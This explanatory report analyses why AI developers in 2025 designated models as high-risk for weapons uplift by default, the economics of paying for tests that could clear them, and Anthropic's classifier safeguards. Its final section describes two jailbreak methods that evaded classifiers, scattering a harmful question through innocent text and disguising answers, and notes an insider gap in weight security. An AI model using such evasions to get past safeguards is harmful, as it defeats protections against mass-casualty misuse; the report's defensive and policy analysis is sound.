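# Treating AI models as high-risk by default and the incentive to build tests that tell them apart

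## What it means to treat a model as high-risk by default

Default designation means treating an AI model as dangerous without finding that it is, because its developer cannot rule out the danger. Between May and August 2025, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each released a model that they treated this way because it might have been able to help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the notable developments of the year, noting that several companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

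Safeguards limit the harm a capable model can do. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests, special access for vetted users, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). A developer can adopt all of these without learning whether the model needed them.

### Thresholds, ruling out and ruling in

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, that calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold behind Anthropic's first designation was called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The corresponding safeguards are called ASL-3. OpenAI's *Preparedness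 Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human involvement. The nearest equivalent in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) concerns a substantial increase in the ability of actors with few resources to cause mass casualties.

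Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' wordings in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that the lower thresholds mean roughly the same thing at all three. They add that the agreement is only in the text. The companies use different baselines. OpenAI asks what a model adds to the tools of 2021, Anthropic's 2025 tests took the tools of 2023 as the baseline, and Google DeepMind compares with having no generative AI at all. The wording is also hard to apply. By 2026 Anthropic's thresholds were CB-1, for substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for substantial help with novel ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. So better tests will not remove the part of the uncertainty about a model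 that comes from not knowing where the threshold lies.

Ruling a model out means showing that it is below a given threshold, and ruling it in means showing that it is above. Anthropic explained the difference in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document it published with the models to report their tests and safeguards. Most of Anthropic's evaluations can only rule a model out. A model that does badly on them lacks the ability in question, but one that does well may or may not have it. Ruling a model in takes much harder work, typically an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

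A model can remain between the two standards for a long time. On a pair of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling a model out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as a reason for more evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. These scores alone would have ruled out neither model, but Anthropic judged the evidence as a whole and ruled Sonnet 4 out while leaving Opus 4 undetermined.

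Treating a model as high-risk by default means assuming it has crossed a risk threshold until it is shown to be below it. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this explicitly. It required the stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold and for any model not yet shown to be, in the words of Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement, "sufficiently far below" one. OpenAI reached the same position less directly. In its framework, OpenAI promised early work on safeguards for a model that looked likely to cross a threshold, and gave its internal Safety Advisory Group three sample responses to test results: find that the model had crossed the threshold, find that it had not, or ask for deeper research. The samples did not include treating a model as over the threshold while the question remained open, but OpenAI did this three months later.

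### The designations of 2025

Claude Opus 4 came first, in May. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons. Some outside experts who had probed the model for dangerous knowledge also reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, had improved too little to need the same treatment. Anthropic called the designation precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Such a provision is an exit, a recognised way to lift a default designation and its safeguards on the basis of evidence.

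Part of the decision, though, came before the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and it wanted to start refining them. The research group Epoch AI soon asked, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, whether the evaluations supported the decision.

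OpenAI followed in July by treating ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of minor gains could together move a model into that category. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High too, again without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the main purpose this time was to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable.

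Another case from August was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company runs "early warning" evaluations, which are meant to trigger an alert when a model approaches a threshold, and Deep Think triggered the alert for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the threshold itself, and it added mitigations as a precaution in the meantime.

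Developers in these cases treated models as high-risk because they were uncertain about the current model or wanted to prepare for the next one. A good enough test could remove the first reason but not the second. OpenAI's main stated reason for the designation was preparation, so it would still have applied if someone had shown in August 2025 that GPT-5 was comfortably below High. Anthropic gave both reasons, so it is hard to say how much a reassuring result on Opus 4 would have changed. The practice continued beyond the first models, and Anterola and colleagues report that precautionary designations were still in force in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, among others.

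### Saturated and discriminating evaluations

A developer learns more from a test when dangerous and harmless models perform differently on it. A discriminating evaluation is a test whose result is likely to differ between models above and below a threshold. An evaluation is saturated when recent models all score so high that it no longer separates them.

How much a pass should raise a developer's suspicion depends on how much more often dangerous models pass the test than harmless ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is above the threshold, and that 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass a certain test. Out of 100 models of each kind, 185 would pass, 95 of them dangerous, so a pass would raise the developer's estimate from 50% to only about 51%. If 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones passed instead, 100 would pass, 80 of them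 dangerous, and a pass would raise the estimate to 80%.

The general rule is that a pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by a ratio, the pass rate of dangerous models divided by the pass rate of harmless ones:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate if dangerous ÷ pass rate if harmless)

The ratio is about 1.06 for the saturated test and 4 for the discriminating test. A model would have to pass 26 separate saturated tests to move the odds as far as passing the discriminating test would. This assumes the 26 results are independent, and they will not be if the tests all draw on the same textbook knowledge.

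The saturated test may well have been useful before harmless models got better at it. Suppose that a few generations ago, only 30% of harmless models could pass it, compared with 95% of dangerous ones. A fail would then have lowered the probability that a model was dangerous from 50% to about 7%, almost enough to rule out danger. Now that 90% of harmless models pass the same test, a fail lowers that probability only to 33%, and hardly any model fails.

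Something like this happened to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Human specialists average about 22% on it. Anthropic had used that figure as its cutoff, but declared the test saturated in May 2025 because even Sonnet 3.7, a model it had ruled out as high-risk, scored above it. Every model OpenAI compared also beat the human baseline. GPT-5's reasoning model and o3, one of its predecessors, each scored a little over 41%. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, so the test can still rank models, but it no longer helps show which side of the high-risk threshold they are on. The two models also performed about equally on SecureBio's wider set of tests, although OpenAI designated GPT-5 as high-risk and had placed its earlier models only on the cusp.

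A test can also fail to tell models apart even when none of them scores near the top. Anthropic compared models' answers to 33 questions on biological weapons with those of human experts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17 questions, and two older Claude models did so on 18. The threshold was 27. The test therefore did not distinguish Opus 4, which Anthropic treated as high-risk, from Sonnet 4, which it ruled out as high-risk. Anthropic put little trust in the scores because they depended too much on who graded the answers.

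### Why the cheap tests saturate first

OpenAI divides its evaluations into automated "scalable evaluations", which it can rerun for every release, and "deep dives", which take far more resources and include expert probing and laboratory studies. Automated tests are limited to questions whose answers a computer can grade. In practice, this means they test written knowledge, which a model trained on text acquires first and which is only part of what an attacker needs. Google DeepMind says the information in its multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that can't answer them is therefore less likely to be dangerous, but a correct answer doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous.

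Anterola and colleagues break a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Existing tests mostly cover planning and the informational part of design. The field has no agreed tests for the later, practical stages, where the potential consequences are highest.

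A model's contribution is hard to judge because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises someone's chance of arriving at a sound plan from 30% to 90%, while the chance of carrying it out stays at 1%. The overall chance triples, from 0.3% to 0.9%, but remains below 1%. A threshold of "significant" help does not specify whether the tripling or the low final chance counts. Experts also disagree about how much the practical stages limit success. Most of those Anthropic consulted thought hands-on skill was important, but some suspected that people overrate it as a barrier, and Anterola and colleagues argue that laboratory automation is lowering that barrier.

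Finding out requires watching people try, and the less expensive way to do that is an uplift trial on paper. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the result for Opus 4 was one of the reasons Anthropic could not rule out that the model was high-risk. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. The developer Reflection ran a small written trial of its own and warned in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and that its results were not statistically significant.

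A wet-lab trial, in which participants do physical laboratory work, would capture much of what the written version leaves out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, stresses the large gap between describing a dangerous design and executing it, and notes that there have been few public attempts to measure help with execution. Such trials need recruits, benches, supervision and months of time, and the time may be the biggest problem. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't argue strongly from those results that the risk is high either. The results of an extensive wet-lab trial it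 supported were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the work ended.

### Who still has a reason to pay

A test is worth running if some possible result would change what the decision-maker does. Suppose a developer has already designated its model as high-risk and switched the safeguards on, and then runs the discriminating test in the example above. If the model passes, the suspicion rises to 80% and the safeguards stay. A fail lowers the suspicion to 20%, but that may still be too high when the weapon could kill a great many people. If it is, the safeguards stay after either result, and the developer has spent months of laboratory work on a test that doesn't change what it does, for a model it may already have replaced.

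The public, governments and rival developers might value that knowledge, but the model's developer usually has the money and always has the model. Once the safeguards are on regardless of the result, it is unclear who still has a reason to pay for the test.

Some hold that treating models as high-risk by default weakens the incentive to build tests that tell them apart, because it removes the decision that the tests would inform. Others agree but see little harm in this, since money and scarce specialists do more good making safeguards work than establishing whether a particular model needs them. Still others expect the incentive to grow, because safeguards are expensive and sometimes block legitimate users, so a developer that has to keep them on by default has a strong reason to fund evidence that could justify removing them.

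## The view that default designation removes the reason to test

On this view, a developer that will keep its safeguards in place regardless of what a test shows has no reason of its own to pay for the test. No published work seems to make this argument in full for AI models. Its parts come from economic research on why firms investigate the risks of their own products, and from accounts of how Anthropic's safety policy affected the company's incentives.

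*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) describes a firm that does not know whether an accident would do a little damage or a lot, so it takes a moderate amount of care. If it finds out, it can drop unnecessary precautions when the damage would be small or add missing ones when the damage would be large. The value of finding out includes both improvements, each weighted by its probability. The information has this value only if the firm gets it before choosing its precautions.

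Default designation removes one of the two improvements a test could bring. The developer has already adopted the precautions that suit a dangerous model, so it has nothing to add if a test shows that the model is dangerous, and nothing to change if the result is unclear. The only remaining benefit of testing is that it might show the model is below the threshold, which would let the developer switch the safeguards off.

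### What a test is worth to the developer

Suppose the safeguards cost S over the model's commercial life, L, including staff, computing and the revenue lost when customers leave because a classifier blocked a harmless request. A test can save some of that money only if the model is below the threshold, which has probability q, and the test then shows this convincingly, which has probability r. The chance of clearing the model is therefore q × r.

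Clearing the model doesn't save the whole of S. Some fraction of the cost, k, will continue because other models need the same classifiers and the same security, so at most (1 − k) × S is left to save. The developer also keeps paying for the safeguards while the test runs. If the test takes a time d, the saving applies only to the share of the model's life that remains, 1 − d/L. Multiplying these together gives:

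private value of the test = q × r × (1 − k) × S × (1 − d/L)

The developer should buy the test if this is more than the test's cost, T. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, by the economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010), uses the same kind of rule for product testing in general. In that paper, a firm investigates only if the cost is no greater than the extra profit it expects from the information.

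An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| S | lifetime cost of the safeguards | $50 million |
| q | chance that the model is below the threshold | 0.3 |
| r | chance that the test shows it, if so | 0.5 |
| d/L | share of the model's life that the test takes | 0.5 |
| T | cost of the test | $3 million |

The chance of clearing the model is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If clearing it would save the full cost of the safeguards for the rest of the model's life (k = 0), the test is worth 15% of $25 million, or $3.75 million, and the developer buys it. If the classifiers already exist and also serve other models, so that 60% of the cost would continue anyway (k = 0.6), the value of the test falls to $1.5 million, which is too little for the developer to buy it.

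With these numbers, the developer buys the test only if k is below 0.2. A faster test would help less than one might expect, because at k = 0.6 even a result on the day of release would be worth only $3 million, the same as the test's cost.

### What the real values might be

The true values differ between developers and models, but r is probably low for today's tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. An r of 0.5 therefore assumes a better test than most of those available, and the first developer to want one may have to pay to invent it as well as to run it.

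The size of k depends on which safeguards are removed. Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls with ASL-3. One requires two people to authorise access to a model's weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A developer can hardly remove such controls for one model while other models that need them are on the same systems. The classifiers are easier to switch off for a single model. Doing so would save the extra computing they use, which Anthropic called moderate, and spare users some wrongly blocked requests.

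Much of the work behind the classifiers would also remain if the company cleared one model, because it would still need the people and routines for the others. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in a personal post that month that teams across the company had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep them cheap and up to date, handle customers' complaints and requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the models elsewhere ran the same protections.

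Anthropic had also spent part of the money before a test could have saved it, because it began preparing the ASL-3 safeguards in anticipation of later models. Money already spent shouldn't affect whether a developer pays for a test now, so S should include only future costs.

This suggests that the motive to test weakens over time and that the rule is only partly responsible. Before May 2025, Anthropic was already clearing models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, to avoid the stronger safeguards. Suppose an early model has q = 0.9 and would require the same $50 million of safeguards, none of them built yet. A quick question set with r = 0.8 that takes 5% of the model's life would be worth about $34 million to the developer, far more than it would cost to run. Since then, models have improved, which lowers q. The quick tests have saturated, which lowers r and lengthens d because only slow trials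 are left. Developers have also built the safeguards, which raises k. The argument is therefore weaker against a developer's first default designation than against its fifth or sixth, when designation has become routine.

### How much proof is enough

The value of r also depends on how much evidence it takes to clear a model. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this problem for new drugs. A company pays for research to persuade a regulator to approve its drug, and everyone sees the results as they come in. The company gains from approval whether or not the drug is good, so it values the research only as a way to get approval. It applies once the evidence is favourable enough for the regulator, and gives up if the evidence becomes so unfavourable that further research would probably cost more than it gained.

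The more evidence the regulator demands, the sooner the company gives up on research. The regulator is tempted to demand a lot because the company bears the cost, but it then gets less research than it wants. It does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard. If the drug looks bad enough at the start, though, the company does no research, no matter what standard the regulator commits to. And whenever research is costly, the company gives up too early from society's point of view under every arrangement that Henry and Ottaviani compare.

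In this model, lifting a default designation is like approving a drug, and the developer is in the drug company's position. If a stricter standard of proof cut r from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example above, the test would be worth $2.25 million even with k = 0, and the developer would no longer buy it. A vague standard has a similar effect, because the developer can't be sure that a good result will be enough. Anthropic's exit for Opus 4 was of this kind, since it allowed the company to lift the protections but didn't require it to. If there is only an even chance that the developer will act on a clearing result, the value of the test halves.

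The comparison with drug approval is inexact because a drug company needs the regulator's permission, while a developer under a voluntary policy decides for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, perhaps considering how outsiders will react. The developer could therefore set a low standard and clear its model with little effort, which would restore its motive to test but give it no reason to test well.

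Henry and Ottaviani's model also shows why the simple formula can be too pessimistic. The company in the model can stop its research when early results look bad. Suppose the $3 million test begins with a $0.5 million pilot that ends the project 60% of the time and never stops a test that would have cleared the AI model. The developer then spends the other $2.5 million only 40% of the time, so the expected cost falls to $1.5 million, which is exactly what the test is worth at k = 0.6.

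### When the result is worth more to other people

Governments could use a test's result to decide how worried to be, and researchers could use it to find out which cheaper tests predict what people can do with a model's help. Suppose the test costs $3 million, and the result is worth $5 million to governments and researchers and $1.5 million to the developer. Someone should run the test, because its total value is $6.5 million. The developer still won't, because it would pay the full $3 million and receive only $1.5 million of that value.

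Economists call this a public good because many people can use it without using it up, and its producer can't easily charge them. The same problem arises among developers. If one trial would be worth $1.5 million to each of three developers, they would gain $4.5 million together, but each would prefer that another pay for it. Results for one model don't fully apply to another, so the problem concerns a trial's method more than its result. A laboratory protocol that works, or a finding that some cheap test predicts laboratory success, would be useful to every developer.

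Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that leading AI companies spend too little on safety research because they bear large upfront costs while much of the benefit goes to others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the point doesn't depend on insurance. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result in a mathematical model where one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers don't pay it for all the benefit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. The gap between benefit and payment is probably wider for biological weapons, since most of the people whom better knowledge would protect aren't customers.

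In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) observed very little investment in testing AI for dangerous capabilities compared with the value of the information. They wrote this before the first default designations, so the shortage can't be entirely due to those designations.

Economic theory doesn't always predict that firms will test too little. Polinsky and Shavell expect a firm to value information less than society does, because its customers keep part of the benefit, but they also find market conditions in which the firm values it more. Their clearest warning is that firms test less when the law makes them publish every result, because they can no longer publish the good results and withhold the bad ones.

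The formula assumes that a developer loses nothing if a test shows that the model is above the threshold, because the safeguards are already on. But such a result might bring lawsuits, alarm customers or invite stricter rules. Suppose it would cost the developer $5 million, and the test has a 50% chance of ruling in a model that is above the threshold. The chance of this result is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and its expected cost is $1.75 million. Even in the favourable case with k = 0, this cuts the test's value from $3.75 million to $2 million, and the developer doesn't buy it.

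Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that knowledge can even have a negative value for a firm that can buy insurance. A firm that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is can insure itself at an average price. If it finds out, it gambles on whether its costs will turn out high or low. Default safeguards have a somewhat similar effect for an AI developer. They make it less risky to remain ignorant, because a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous has less need to worry about what the model might do.

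### Compared with other rules

Whether default designation discourages testing depends on the rule it replaces. If developers could treat every model as harmless until someone showed otherwise, a test that cleared a model would save nothing, because there would be no safeguards to remove, and a test that found it high-risk would require the developer to start paying for safeguards. With k = 0 and the other invented numbers unchanged, the developer would have a 35% chance of having to pay $25 million for safeguards over the remaining half of the model's life. That would add an average of $8.75 million to the test's $3 million price.

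The legal scholar Wagner (2004) criticises existing laws for creating incentives like these. These laws don't require firms to assess the harm they might cause, and they impose extra regulation on firms that do assess it. Wagner argues that when the stakes are high, firms avoid producing incriminating information and spend money on discrediting public research suggesting their activities are harmful.

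Legal liability can give a firm a reason to test even if the rules presume that its product is safe. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) as finding that a firm gathers the right amount of information under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Because the firm bears the whole cost of its ignorance, it has the same interest as society in finding out. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was less careful than the law demands, and its incentive to gather information depends on details such as whether a court considers its failure to investigate as well as its precautions.

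Liability helps less with the worst risks. Trout points out that a firm can't lose more than its assets, which weakens its incentive to take care when the damage could exceed them. A successful biological attack could do far more damage than a developer could pay for. Liability also gives a developer less reason to test once it has adopted the stronger safeguards. In Shavell's model, a firm wants information so that it can choose the right precautions, and default designation largely settles which precautions it takes.

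At the other extreme, the designation has no exit. The developer would have to keep the safeguards whatever it found, so k would equal 1 and the formula would give zero. This is the only case in which default designation completely removes the financial reason to test. Anthropic's 2025 designation had an exit, but Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's 2026 policy commits it to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. An individual model could still exit if it fell below the thresholds, but Anthropic has to keep the protections available as long as any of its models counts as having reached them, which raises k.

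A default high-risk designation that evidence can lift thus gives a developer more reason to test than a presumption of safety would. Someone worried about a lack of tests can still object to how developers use the designation, but that worry doesn't support presuming that models are safe.

### The next threshold

The motive to test may shift to the next threshold. When Anthropic designated Opus 4, it still had to rule out the need for even stronger protections, and failing to do so would have cost much more. Suppose the safeguards at the next threshold would cost $500 million, the developer has built none of them yet, and the model has an 80% chance of being below that threshold. With r and d/L unchanged, a test there is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × $500 million × 0.5, or $100 million, far more than the $3 million it would cost.

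Anthropic seems to have faced something like this pressure under its old policy. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the company would have had to pause or slow its work on AI. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund also write that the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached the higher thresholds, because they would trigger very burdensome measures.

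The $100 million incentive to test isn't necessarily an incentive to test accurately, because the developer gains from any result that clears the model, including a mistaken one. If the test also cleared one in five models that were above the threshold, it would be worth another $10 million to the developer (0.2 × 0.2 × $500 million × 0.5). Fear of causing a disaster, or of being caught out later, may outweigh that, but the saving on safeguards alone favours an easy test over one that tells models apart.

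A good test at the higher threshold would not settle the question at the lower one either. A model that fails it might be just below the higher threshold or far below the lower one. In a mathematical model by Bova and colleagues, evaluators estimate how dangerous an AI system is from the most severe capability that any test has detected. If no tests cover some stretch of the scale, a system can advance through it without the estimate changing. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests of more severe dangers with tests close to the current estimated level of AI capabilities. If developers spent all their testing money on the next threshold, they would lose track of how far their models had gone past the last one.

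Anthropic has since lowered the stakes of crossing its higher thresholds. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause, and it now presents the most demanding security measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky expects this to make honest risk assessment easier, but lower stakes also make a test result that clears a model less valuable. If the cost of crossing the next threshold fell from $500 million to $50 million, the value of the test would fall from $100 million to $10 million. That would still justify a $3 million trial, but not an expensive series of them.

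### Reasons to test that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a developer tests only to save money on safeguards. Anthropic's behaviour is evidence against this. According to Karnofsky, in the nine months or so after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, its efforts to determine the size of the risk included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, which was neither quick nor cheap.

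Karnofsky's account suggests one reason, since he had hoped that policies like Anthropic's would build a shared understanding of whether AI systems were becoming dangerous. A company that wants governments to act may value evidence of danger, even about its own model, so the bad news that discouraged testing in the earlier example could become a reason to test. Such a company might pay for an evaluation that tells dangerous models from safe ones when an ordinary profit-seeking firm would not. Anthropic's trial therefore doesn't show that other developers would do the same.

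Developers may also test out of curiosity, for their reputation, or because their staff care about the answer. In the example with k = 0.6, these motives would need to add only $1.5 million of value to make the test worth buying. Anthropic's 2026 policy also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with an overall assessment of the danger from its models, and it needs evidence for the report even if its safeguards don't depend on that evidence. Williams and Freund caution that the company still largely judges its own progress, so an inconclusive report may have few consequences for the company.

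Another problem with the argument is that a default designation settles only whether to have the stronger safeguards. The developer still has to choose what the classifiers should block, which customers to exempt and how much inconvenience to accept. Bova and colleagues mention that organisations test to learn why systems are becoming more dangerous, to predict new sources of risk and to look for ways of reducing it. Even if everyone already agrees that a model needs a classifier, a test showing which steps of making a weapon the model helps with most could change the classifier's design.

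Such tests aren't always the ones that would show whether a model is high-risk. To improve a classifier, a developer needs to know which answers are dangerous and how people get past the classifier, and a few experts can often find that out in weeks by attacking the system. The developer doesn't need to compare people who have the model with people who don't, or wait months for laboratory results.

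## The view that default designation frees effort for safeguards

Someone can accept that default designation weakens the motive to test and still favour it, because it frees a developer's scarce specialists to work on safeguards instead of arguing over whether a model is dangerous.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, distinguishes two ways to show that an AI system is safe. A developer can show that the system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, thought that companies had done the first badly. They said that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology, but their test results didn't show it. If so, a developer that moves to the second kind of argument gives up evidence that wasn't worth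 much. (Stein-Perlman doesn't draw that conclusion, and had doubts about the safeguards too.)

Anthropic's own argument was that it wanted the protections ready before it needed them. In the technical report published with its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic added that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. A developer that insists on determining a model's status before applying protections will therefore wait longest for the models nearest the threshold.

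Safeguards can also stay useful longer than test results, because developers can reuse a classifier on a new model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with others guarding Opus 4. They thought the change of model had little effect on the comparison, because earlier work had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

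### The policy as a spur

Karnofsky gives the best testimony that early designation helped. He had hoped from the start that safety policies would work as "forcing functions". A company that has publicly tied a capability level to a set of protections will be embarrassed if it reaches that level without them, so it tries hard to have them ready.

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer has tried to block. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models now resist them on a few weapons topics to a degree the company would not have reached without something very like its policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination, because the work fell to teams with different managers and different ideas of what was dangerous, many of them busy with other work. Because the goal was public and the leadership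 supported it, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could meet these teams regularly and follow decisions that might weaken the protections. Otherwise, Karnofsky thinks, only some teams would have prioritized the work, and robustness would have been low because so many things have to go right at once.

The pressure continued after the launch. Anthropic had published its reasons for believing that its protections met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered exempting a customer or changing a classifier, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update.

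This is evidence for the policy as a whole, of which default designation is only one part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) presented the first version of the technique in January 2025, four months before Anthropic designated any model. A policy that required safeguards only after a positive finding would also have given the company a reason to prepare, but the preparations could have slipped whenever a test looked reassuring. Once Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model regardless, its staff had a deadline that didn't depend on test results.

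The ASL-3 target was also achievable. Karnofsky thinks forcing functions work best when the target is ambitious but achievable, and the protections against state-backed attackers that Anthropic's old policy implied for its higher thresholds were far out of reach. The urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. Anthropic could pursue long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve its security gradually and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. Default designation at those thresholds would have freed people to work on safeguards that nobody knew how to build.

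### What Anthropic built

Experts Anthropic consulted said that making a weapon takes a long time and that a model would contribute mostly through repeated help along the way. The company therefore concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work reliably on many different questions and could give an attacker weeks of assistance. It didn't try to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

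The main defence is a set of classifiers, which are separate language models. They check users' requests and the guarded model's answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of its models into three kinds: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and relevant to weapons but possibly acceptable. It then had a language model produce examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

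Slower monitoring systems look for anything the classifiers missed. They can't block an answer in time, but they can find jailbreaks and count the harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Anthropic also pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. When someone finds one, a language model generates many variations on it and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Organisations that pass a check on their legitimacy and security can get exemptions.

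None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights and runs the model without the classifiers. Anthropic limits outgoing data to make such theft harder. Because the weights are so large, a thief has to copy them slowly or cause a noticeable surge in traffic. The limits were preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed.

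Stein-Perlman was more impressed by the classifiers than by the security. By August 2025 Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, had published decent evidence that their safeguards against jailbreaks were robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. xAI, which had also begun to treat its model Grok 4 as possibly dangerous, claimed to have filters for chemical weapons, but the model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. On theft of model weights, Stein-Perlman thought xAI's assurances were very implausible and Google DeepMind's were credible but too modest for the risk, while OpenAI hadn't said which attackers it could withstand. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but shortly before it had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to exclude employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process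 the weights. Since outsiders can often hack an insider, that exclusion may leave a large gap. A developer that stops trying to show that its model is harmless depends on both its jailbreak safeguards and its security.

### Robustness, false positives and cost

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to compute costs. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000 that Sharma and colleagues used.

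Attackers found two ways past the safeguards. They could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through an innocent-looking text, such as a computer program, and tell the model to reassemble them. Or they could have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavourings, so that it looked harmless to a classifier without access to the question.

Cunningham and colleagues dealt with both by having one classifier read the question and the answer together. This "exchange classifier" took about 50% more computation to run than the old pair. To reduce that, they put a small classifier in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges to the large one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes, and added probes to the second stage.

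They tested each version by paying people to get it to answer eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.67 |
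| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| Two stages with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | under 0.025 |

The safeguards have clearly become less burdensome. The last system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4, and in a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic it refused about one harmless query in 2,000.

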